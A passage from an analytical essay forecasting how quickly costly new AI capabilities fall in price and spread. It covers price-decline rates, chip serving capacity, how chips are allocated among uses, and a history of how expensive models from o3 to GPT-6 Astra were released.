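| Algorithms alone, from Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 4.8 |
| Fixed score, low estimate | 5 | 3.3 |
| Fixed score, high estimate | 10 | 2.3 |
| Emberson and Roodman's average | 13 | 2.1 |

Large errors in the starting price have a limited effect on the forecast date because the formula uses logarithms. A first estimate that is ten times too high, as o3's may have been for a while, makes the forecast one year late if the price falls tenfold a year and 1.4 years late if it falls fivefold. Large wage differences similarly have a limited effect. If the price falls tenfold a year, a system that costs as much as a $200-an-hour lawyer would cost as much as a $20-an-hour worker one year later.

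The price would reach parity sooner if it fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose it started at $10,000 an hour and fell by 66% in the first quarter after the demonstration, with the quarterly decline slowing evenly to 32% over two years. The system would cost about $270 an hour after one year, $50 after about 20 months and about $30 after two years. Twenty months is still too long for deployment to count as abrupt. Reaching $50 within a single year would require a 200-fold drop, which is faster than any of these averages except the top of Epoch AI's old per-token range.

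The evidence has a serious gap, though, because all these rates come from tests with short, checkable answers, on which AI was already fairly cheap when it first did well. Nobody has a price series for a whole job that AI first did at thousands of dollars an hour. An expensive system might become cheaper faster than average, because its developers have much to gain from making it efficient. It might also become cheaper more slowly, if the job needs a large model and a long chain of work.

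### A steady fall can look sudden

A purely illustrative example shows how sharply use could rise as the price falls. Suppose the hourly value of tasks is log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The median is $30 an hour and the standard deviation is half a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of tasks are worth between $9.50 and $95 an hour. A task is worth automating once the AI's hourly price, P, is below its value. The share of such tasks is:

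1 − Φ((log₁₀ P − log₁₀ 30) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The price starts at $10,000 an hour.

| Years after first demonstration | Price at tenfold a year | Share of tasks worth automating | Share if the price falls fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | $100 | 15% | 1% |
| 3 | $10 | 83% | 20% |
| 4 | $1 | 99.8% | 71% |

If the price falls tenfold a year, by the same proportion every month, the share barely changes in the first year but rises by 68 percentage points in the third. Most of Ord's new groups of users would therefore arrive within those twelve months. A government that tracked only how much people used AI might see little reason to prepare until the second year, but tracking the price could let it anticipate the jump from the start.

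Deployment would be much more gradual if the value of tasks varied more widely. With a standard deviation of a factor of ten, 6% of tasks would be worth automating after one year, 30% after two and 68% after three. Real work is hard to place between these cases, partly because a job's hourly pay is a poor guide to the value of its most urgent hour.

The share of work worth automating also rises sooner when measured by value than by number of tasks. If every task in the original example takes the same time, the few worth automating after one year account for 3% of the total value of the work. After two years, 15% of tasks are worth automating, and they account for 54% of the value. High earners would therefore feel the change about a year before most workers did, and the seller's potential revenue would grow well before the number of users did.

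Use would lag behind these shares while firms reorganised, and some firms may also choose to wait. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one is only weeks or months away. A firm that expects the price to fall by 90% in a year may put off a project that would already break even. These delays would keep use low while the capability is expensive and could make the later jump in use sharper.

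The example counts as gradual deployment because more than two years pass before AI is worth using for a large share of the work, and the boundary between abrupt and gradual is about a year. But someone who first noticed the deployment in the second year would probably call it abrupt.

### What could stop the fall

A model may need some minimum size to do a job, which would put a floor under the price. Epoch AI thinks models below some number of parameters probably can't be strong general agents, however much they are distilled. Prices have fallen more slowly for older levels of performance, which may be an early sign of such a floor, but the price of a two-year-old score was still falling nearly fivefold a year. Any floor for the science questions is evidently below $0.0004 an answer. The floor for a lawyer's job could be much higher, and deployment would depend on whether it is above or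 below a lawyer's pay.

Distilled models also seem to fail more often on unusual cases, which could cancel much of the saving on long tasks. In the earlier example of a legal case with 50 steps, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 61% of cases. A distilled version that gets each step right 97% of the time would succeed on only 22%. If each of its attempts costs a tenth as much, each success costs only about 3.6 times less, not counting the cost of finding the failures. In some legal work, a single undetected failure could cost more than the whole saving.

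Benchmarks tend to hide this weakness because distilled models do unusually well on them. Test questions can also leak into training data. Zhu looked for leakage in the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale, and found signs of it in six of the nine that could be checked. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated price decline from 53% to 30% a year under one method of handling measurement error. Under the study's preferred method, the estimate dropped from 40% to 29%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

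Contamination would also bias Emberson and Roodman's estimates upward, because a cheap new model that had seen the test questions would seem to match an expensive older one. According to Hindustan Times, training to the test can't by itself explain a fall as large as the one they found. Even so, their 13-fold figure is more likely to overstate than understate how fast the price of useful work falls. Five- to tenfold seems a safer range for planning, though it also comes from benchmarks and so has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

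If software stopped improving, the price would fall only as fast as chips became more cost-effective. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares Nvidia's GB300 with its P100 from 2016. In constant dollars, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. At that rate, a 200-fold fall in price would take considerably longer than the time between the two chips' releases. If the price of the $10,000 system fell to $1,000 after a year and then depended on hardware alone, it would take another seven and a half years to reach $50.

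The fall in prices appears to have paused once already. Zhu's index fell only in 2025 and was roughly flat from January to July 2026. This is weak evidence of a real halt, because the index moves in steps when new models appear, and two months account for half of its total fall. The uncertainty for those seven months also allows for a 17% drop. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks.

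If the price really did stop falling, the effect would depend on the level at which it stopped. In the adoption example, if the price stayed at $1,000 an hour, AI would be worth using for only one task in a thousand, and the expensive period would last until someone found a new way to lower the price. At $200 an hour, AI would be worth using for 5% of tasks, which account for 31% of the value. Lawyers and engineers would then face serious competition from AI, while most other workers would face none.

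## How much work the available chips can do

Most law firms would have a reason to use an AI lawyer that cost $50 an hour to run, but there might not be enough chips for all of them to use it at once. A chip shortage could then slow deployment even after the price had fallen far enough for firms to want it. This depends on serving capacity, which is how much work a given stock of chips can do when running models.

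### How a rack of chips serves its users

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model at the time. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these Blackwell-generation chips by the end of 2025, making up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that the chips work together in racks of 72.

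A rack first processes all the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel and stores the results in memory, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every word of the answer. This step takes a lot of arithmetic, which the rack can do in about a millisecond for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

The rack then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to move the model's weights from memory to the processors. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights at half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data, is 576 terabytes a second, so moving the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single token takes far less time, so the processors are idle most of the time.

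To waste less of this time, the rack serves many users together and moves the weights once for all of them. The number of users it serves at once is the batch size, B. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the rack finishes the whole batch in about

max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds.

The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. Only the longer one matters, because the rack can do the arithmetic for one user's prompt while it moves data for another user's answer. The rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 670,000 with 870. Beyond that point arithmetic becomes the limit, so a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without producing more tokens a second.

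Context length, the amount of text the model has to take into account, also makes a large difference. A longer prompt needs more arithmetic, and its stored results take up more memory and take longer to move. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, there is no gain from serving more than about 130 users at once on the rack.

These are ideal figures. In the 111 real test runs that Epoch AI compared with its formulas, the chips achieved about 65% of their stated speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data. After correcting for this and allowing for speculative decoding, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second with the shorter prompts. All the Blackwell chips together could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Making the prompt 16 times as long cuts output 40-fold. This matters for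 a capability that depends on long chains of work, because an agent halfway through a legal case would have to keep track of a great deal of text.

### Is demand outgrowing supply?

At the end of 2025 the chips could easily handle ordinary use. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input, which Epoch AI converts to about 130 million output tokens a second. Heavy use by programmers would be harder to serve. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta do, or as much as some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could produce with the longest prompts.

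Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough measures of demand have been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple each year relative to supply. Sellers would then raise the price of the largest models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones.

Token counts probably exaggerate the growth in demand for chips, though. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Agents used 14 times as many tokens there in August 2026 as in February, but more than 85% of their tokens came from text the system had already processed and kept in memory. Such tokens need far less computation than new ones, although they still occupy scarce memory. The demand figures also mix small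 models with large ones.

Rising prices are some evidence of a real shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic also reduced its customers' quotas at busy times.

### From tokens to copies

The number of copies of a system that can run at once is the serving capacity divided by the compute each copy needs. Suppose each copy writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed users find acceptable. With 128,000-token prompts, the Blackwell chips could run about 14 million copies of Kimi K2.6. If a new capability needed 100 times as many tokens for the same work, the chips could do the work of about 140,000 copies.

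In a later paper, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many AI agents could run at once at the end of 2027. They start with expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is 33 million to 171 million agents on the best current models (the full range is given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*).

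Because agents can run around the clock, they could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, so an agent on a frontier model seems to need roughly 11 to 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent.

If a new capability needed 100 times as much compute as today's frontier agents, the available chips could run 330,000 to 1.7 million copies. Those copies would work as many hours as 1.4 million to 7 million employees, enough to transform a profession but not the whole economy. The totals would be lower if some chips were not yet installed or were being used for training. The hours are also not adjusted for quality, and Epoch AI found that current models don't meet its standard for an employee. Such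 estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI had earlier calculated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

We can also work out the number of copies from the running cost, if we assume that nearly all of it goes on renting chips. Suppose the computing power of one Nvidia H100 rents for $5 an hour. A system that costs $10,000 an hour to run then uses 2,000 H100s per copy. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, enough to run 8,000 copies if they were used for nothing else. At $50 an hour, each copy would use ten H100s, and the world could run 1.6 million copies. If rents were lower, the same running cost would pay for more chips per copy, so fewer copies could run.

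Cost parity therefore doesn't mean there are enough chips for everyone who wants to use the system at that price. If customers wanted ten million copies and the chips could run only 1.6 million, the seller could keep charging well above $50 until more chips arrived, even though the running cost had fallen.

### Why the growth figures differ

Published rates of growth in AI hardware range from 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year because they measure different things. The highest comes from a new index of how well chips run agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to sales data and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

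*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the combined capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Each simulated request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, so chips with large, fast memories do well. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only half of its peak arithmetic capacity. The index measures what the hardware could do in principle, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half of the predicted output.

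Three of the other figures come from Epoch AI's work on chip sales. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total computing power has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The May estimate also put growth in total memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year.

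| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Peak arithmetic of all chips | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Computing power of all chips | since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Capacity for agents of new chips sold in a quarter | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Output of a model of fixed size | May 2026 projection | 3.4-fold |
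| Memory bandwidth of all chips | trend in May 2026 | 4.1-fold |
| Capacity for agents of all chips | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold |

The 4.6-fold growth is unlikely to continue. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the total stock ends up growing at that rate too. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, so growth in the total should slow towards 3.3-fold unless sales growth speeds up. The chips themselves also improved unusually fast that year. By Li's index, a GB300 can do as much agent work as eight of the older H200s, but Nvidia's next platform improves on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold.

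The size of that improvement is uncertain. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports test results of 57.5 simultaneous agents for a GB300 and 1.4 for an H200, a 41-fold difference. The test, from Artificial Analysis, counts only agents that get their answers at a required speed. An older chip that can barely reach that speed will serve very few agents, which may explain some of the gap between 41 and eight.

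For a forecast over several years, 3.4-fold is a reasonable middle figure, although growth in peak arithmetic has recently been slower than that.

### How long a hundredfold shortfall would last

Suppose customers want 100 times as many copies of a new system as the available chips can run. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and nothing else changes, it will meet this demand after log(100)/log(3.4) = 3.8 years. At 2.6-fold growth a year, this would take 4.8 years, and at 4.6-fold, 3.0 years.

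Developers would also make the system more efficient. If they made it five to ten times cheaper to run each year, in line with the price declines in the previous section, the number of copies would appear to grow 17- to 34-fold a year. The shortfall would then end after 1.3 to 1.6 years.

That is too fast, because both rates include the benefit of better chips. When a new Nvidia chip can run more agents for the same money, serving capacity rises and the price of an agent's work falls, so multiplying the two rates counts the improvement twice. Also, price cuts that come out of sellers' profits don't free any chips. A safer estimate combines the growth in capacity with the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms alone. The number of copies then grows about tenfold a year, and the shortfall lasts about two years.

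| Assumptions | Yearly growth in copies | Years to close the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| More and better chips only | 3.4-fold | 3.8 |
| The same, plus the full fall in price (counts chips twice) | 17- to 34-fold | 1.6 to 1.3 |
| The same, plus better algorithms only | 10.2-fold | 2.0 |
| Chips and algorithms, but customers want twice as many copies each year | 5.1-fold relative to demand | 2.8 |

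The last row is probably the most realistic, since a useful system tends to attract more users as people learn what it can do. A shortage of two or three years would be consistent with gradual deployment. But these calculations assume that the system keeps the same share of the world's chips, and a very valuable system might get a much larger share.

### Taking chips from other uses

Most AI chips don't run frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The other chips are used to recommend posts and ads, run open-weight models, generate images and video, and support work in biology and robotics, among other things.

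A laboratory with one-eighth of the world's AI compute could expand at most eightfold by taking everyone else's chips. Doing so immediately would shrink a hundredfold shortfall to 12.5-fold, and improvements in chips and algorithms would close the rest in about 1.1 years if demand stayed constant. If the laboratory got half the world's chips, closing the gap would take about 1.4 years. Reallocation could therefore cut this shortage from two years to not much more than one, close to the boundary between gradual and abrupt deployment. It could almost eliminate a tenfold shortage. The laboratory could also move its own chips from research to customers, and OpenAI's changes in August to Astra's chip allocation suggest that a company can do this within days.

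Getting chips from other companies takes longer, but not always very long. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. That is at most about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. xAI competes with Anthropic, but was evidently willing to rent out its chips for a high enough price.

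Anthropic's total spending on computing also rose quickly, from a reported $3 billion or so in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second and, according to Epoch AI, nearly $10 billion in the third. Some of the increase may reflect higher rents, but a company whose product is in great demand can evidently get much more computing power within six months.

Contracts limit how many chips are available at any one time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and that Google rents many of its own chips to outside customers instead of giving them to its AI laboratory. These customers may not want to give up their access, and new agreements can take years to fulfil. But a laboratory seeking more chips could bargain with a small number of owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft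 and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A laboratory also has to outbid the chips' current users. Meta's recommendation systems bring in advertising revenue, so Meta would want at least that much in return for the chips. A laboratory could not recover that price from a system that cost $10,000 an hour to run and did work worth $200. Reallocation therefore does little to shorten the period before cost parity, while a capability still costs more to run than its work is worth. After cost parity, buyers have reason to pay for more chips, so reallocation would make deployment more abrupt.

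Money for entirely new chips may be harder to find. By the middle of 2026, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI projected in June that investment by five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. It concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. But once the leading laboratories have absorbed most of the existing chips, sustaining fourfold growth in their computing power would require total investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

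Chip factories could not respond quickly to a sudden rise in demand either. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025, so little was left to divert from other products. In the first year after a breakthrough, most of the extra capacity would have to come from existing chips and those already on order.

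There may also be spare chips. Li and Bye calculate that selling only a fifth of the computing power available through 2027 to customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for roughly 20–40% of that fifth. This is hard to reconcile with the shortage that Epoch AI expected in May, and which forecast is right depends largely on whether demand keeps growing as fast as token counts suggested. If companies end up with too many chips, they could use the spare ones to run a valuable new capability straight away, and deployment would be more abrupt.

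### Which work gets the chips first

When chips are scarce, economic theory suggests that they should go to the work where they are worth most. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sets out a model of an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, but each kind takes a different amount of computing. If a piece of work would cost W in wages, takes α units of compute, and each unit is worth A in its best other use, then a business gains from automating it when

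W > A × α, or equivalently W/α > A.

Chips go first to the work that saves the most money per chip-hour, which may not be the best-paid work. Suppose an hour of legal work pays $200 and takes an AI ten chip-hours, while an hour of customer support pays $30 and takes one. Each chip-hour then saves $20 in legal work or $30 in customer support. At a rent of $5 per chip-hour, the AI lawyer would cost only $50 an hour. But if there are enough support calls to keep every chip busy, competition for chips would push the rent up to nearly $30 and the AI lawyer's running cost to nearly $300, so law firms would have to wait.

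Restrepo describes two kinds of transition to such an economy. In the first, computing power is the limit. AI can do the work in principle, but businesses automate it only when they have enough chips to make it worthwhile. Among the tasks that people with a given skill can do, businesses first automate those that need the least computing. Workers move gradually to the remaining tasks, and wages change without sudden jumps, though they may fall for a time. In the second, chips are plentiful and algorithms are the limit. Businesses automate each task as soon as AI can do it, so employment in that task drops at once. Restrepo thinks the real transition could combine the two.

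These transitions broadly match gradual and abrupt deployment, except that a change can be smooth in Restrepo's sense and still be very fast. If the supply of chips grew tenfold in a year, businesses could automate a large share of work within months, one task after another.

In his model, the economy as a whole also does best by giving science a larger share of compute at first and reducing it later, if knowledge starts out below the level that the available research effort could sustain. Early discoveries are more useful because each one makes every later hour of computing more productive. This supports the idea that a laboratory would use an expensive system for its own research before selling it widely, and there are already signs of such use. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month.

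But Restrepo's result describes what would be best for society, and companies have different incentives. A laboratory gains directly from research that makes its own models cheaper, but it would keep much less of the benefit from basic research in medicine, and might rent those chips to a bank instead. The model also assumes competitive markets in which chips can move freely between uses, with none of the contracts that tie them up in practice. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

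An expensive new capability would therefore probably go first to AI research and to a few urgent problems worth thousands of dollars an hour. As it needed fewer chips, it would spread to programming and other work that earns a lot per hour of chip time. Some well-paid professions might come later than their wages suggest, because their work involves long documents and many steps. Restrepo thinks businesses may never automate some jobs, such as those in hospitality and live entertainment, because the chips would always be worth more elsewhere.

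## How costly models have been released since December 2024

Since OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, companies have put some expensive models on general sale immediately, limited others to selected customers, and kept a few off the market. If running cost were the main obstacle to deployment, we would expect the most expensive models to take longest to reach ordinary customers.

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens of input and output. Where a newer version replaced a model, the later price is that of the newer version. The last column gives the access gate, which is whatever the developer or a government said limited who could use the model. A dash marks something that had not happened by early December 2026 or is unconfirmed. TecAdmin (2026), a technology site, compiled the dates and prices of the autumn releases from the companies' own announcements.

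| Model | First demonstration | First outside access | General availability | Launch price | Later price | Stated access gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Dec 2024 | — | Apr 2025, as a different model | — | $2 input | — |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 for programmers, later for most subscribers | $75 / $150 | Withdrawn | Shortage of chips |
| Mathematics-olympiad systems | July 2025 | 1 Aug 2025, Google's system only | — | — | — | — |
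| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026, after a leak in March | Apr 2026 | — | $25 / $125 | $10 / $50, then $8 / $40 | Risk of misuse |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, interrupted from 12 June to 1 July | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | Export controls; capacity, for subscribers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | — | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | Risk of misuse; export controls |
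| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Aug 2026 | 3 Sept 2026 | In stages after 3 Sept 2026 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | Cybersecurity risk |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Sept 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20, planned for 1 Dec | Safety testing |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By Oct 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
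| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | $8 / $40 | — | Limits on risky topics only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 17 Nov 2026 | 17 Nov 2026 | $8 / $40 | — | Limits on cybersecurity work only |

GPT-4.5 had the highest price of these models, but any programmer with a paid account could use it on the day OpenAI announced it. GPT-5.6 Sol cost a fifth as much per token of output and took 13 days to reach the public.

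### Demonstrations without a product

The o3 preview is the only one of these models known to have cost thousands of dollars per task, and OpenAI never sold it. OpenAI instead released a weaker o3 in April 2025, plausibly because of the preview's cost, though the company may also have wanted a model better suited to everyday work. The released o3 later sold for $2 per million input tokens, and TecAdmin lists its shutdown date as 11 December 2026.

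In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 1 August Google announced that it was sharing its system with a small group of mathematicians and academics. Later that month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that the company had better models than GPT-5 but could not offer them "because we don't have the capacity", according to Fortune (2025). He did not name the models, so we can't tell whether he meant the olympiad system. He also had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was explaining why OpenAI needed to spend so much on data centres. Even so, this is the plainest statement by any laboratory head that a finished model was kept from customers by a lack of chips.

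Less is known about why OpenAI has not released the model that produced its 700 or more mathematical proofs. The model might cost too much to run for customers, need more safety testing, or be worth more to OpenAI's own researchers. Mathematicians can use the proofs without access to the model.

### GPT-4.5 and its quick withdrawal

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described the model as "very large and compute-intensive". GPT-4.5 answered without thinking first, so its high cost came from its size and applied to every question.

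OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025 to subscribers on its Pro plan and to programmers on every paid tier of its API, the interface that lets other software use a model for a per-token fee. It planned to add the cheaper Plus plan the following week, and business and university customers a week after that. Quartz reported that Altman wrote he had wanted to launch on Plus and Pro together, but that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips that run the models. The shortage delayed the release by about a week for most individual subscribers.

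GPT-4.5's test results help explain why few customers would have paid $150 per million tokens of output. Testers preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model, in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI already sold, scored 87% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 37% for GPT-4.5. It also scored higher on difficult science questions (80% to 71%) and on one of two programming tests. GPT-4.5 scored higher on the other, 33% to 11%.

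When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep the model in the API, because it had to balance "supporting current capabilities with building future models". Ord says OpenAI announced plans to retire GPT-4.5 about a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* now recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most purposes. Each costs $2 per million input tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5.

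GPT-4.5 partly fits the pattern of gradual deployment, since it was very expensive and never became a mass product. But OpenAI replaced it with models that cost less than a thirtieth as much for input, rather than keeping it on sale and reaching new groups of customers as its price fell. The case is also weak evidence about a capability that customers cannot get elsewhere, because cheaper models already offered most of what GPT-4.5 did.

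### Mythos Preview, expensive and restricted

Anthropic's Mythos models more plausibly had a new capability. Fortune (2026) first reported the model's existence in March 2026, after a data leak. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, quoted a leaked draft in which Anthropic called it "very expensive for us to serve" and warned that it would be expensive for customers too. This is second-hand evidence about a draft, and Anthropic may have changed its mind before the announcement. But the eventual price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

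When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said it was restricting access for safety reasons. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and attackers could have used it to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave the model to technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix the weaknesses first. The company later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

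Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for the participants' use. At $125 per million output tokens, the full amount would buy 800 billion tokens, or about $2 million worth for each of the first fifty or so organisations. Price was therefore not the main reason the group was small. A price this high would not normally keep a model off the market either, since OpenAI had openly sold GPT-4.5 for more. A chip shortage could still have led Anthropic to prefer a small group, because it would not have had enough chips to serve the general public with a model that was expensive to run and in great demand.

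The restriction on ordinary use lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also charged less than half as much for the new model as for Mythos Preview, and the new model was at least comparable in most cases.

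The new safeguards and the lower price arrived on the same day, so we can't tell from the two-month delay which one Anthropic had been waiting for. Before the June launch, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had the safeguards needed for a general release. It may have made quick progress on safeguards, or decided it could release the model sooner by blocking whole subjects. Just over a week before the launch, it had also filed confidentially to go public, which gave it commercial reasons to open access.

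Comparing the two versions of the model, Fable and Mythos, gives better evidence. They should cost about the same to run and have the same price, but anyone can pay for Fable, while only organisations vetted by Anthropic can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that this was still true after the November releases, when both cost $8 and $40. Since running cost cannot explain this difference in access, safety policy has probably kept Mythos-level hacking ability from the general public since April, while the same model's ability to write ordinary software went on sale to everyone in June.

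### Fable 5 and the subscribers

Running cost mattered more in how Anthropic treated subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee. At launch, the company said it would include Fable 5 in paid plans until 22 June, then charge for it by use until it had "sufficient capacity" to include it again. Anthropic changed the plan several times. It extended the offer after a government order interrupted access, and Willison (2026) noted on 12 July that it had moved the end date to 19 July. The company had wanted to learn how much demand and computing power it would have before committing to cheap access for subscribers.

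Anthropic eventually kept Fable 5 in the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, but let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it. People on the $20 Pro plan got a single $100 credit, then had to pay for each use. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released to the public nine days earlier. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up chips for Fable 5. The Decoder also thought competition was the likely reason, and reported that Anthropic admitted that demand had been hard to manage and that it was still adding capacity.

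Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* shows that the Pro plan still excluded all three Fable models from its normal allowance in early December. This exclusion resembles Ord's price tiers, in which a new capability goes first to those who pay most. A safety policy would not explain it, because Pro subscribers who pay by use get the same model with the same safeguards as Max subscribers.

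The July reversal complicates the explanation. Anthropic found enough chips for its Max subscribers soon after a rival offered them a similar model. It could presumably have done so earlier by taking chips from training or other customers. A company that says it lacks capacity often means that it has a more valuable use for its chips, and a competitor can change which use is most valuable.

The price of Mythos-class models fell from $125 per million output tokens in April to $50 in June and $40 in November. This 3.1-fold fall over seven months would be about sevenfold a year if it continued, which is within the five- to tenfold range that Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues found for a fixed level of capability. The newer models were also better, so the price of April's level of performance may have fallen further. But this trend is based on only two price cuts, and we don't know how much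 of the fall came from Anthropic accepting lower profits.

### GPT-6 Astra, from a few organisations to subscribers

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's first mathematical results in August 2026 and began releasing the model on 3 September. The first users were a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI promised access "in the coming days" to subscribers on four paid plans, API users and customers of two cloud companies.

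The wait annoyed people, and NewsBricks reported the following week that subscribers and programmers still had no access. Altman thanked them for their patience and said OpenAI wanted to put Astra "in everyone's hands", but gave no date. The model then reached different plans and products at different times, so it has no single date of general availability.

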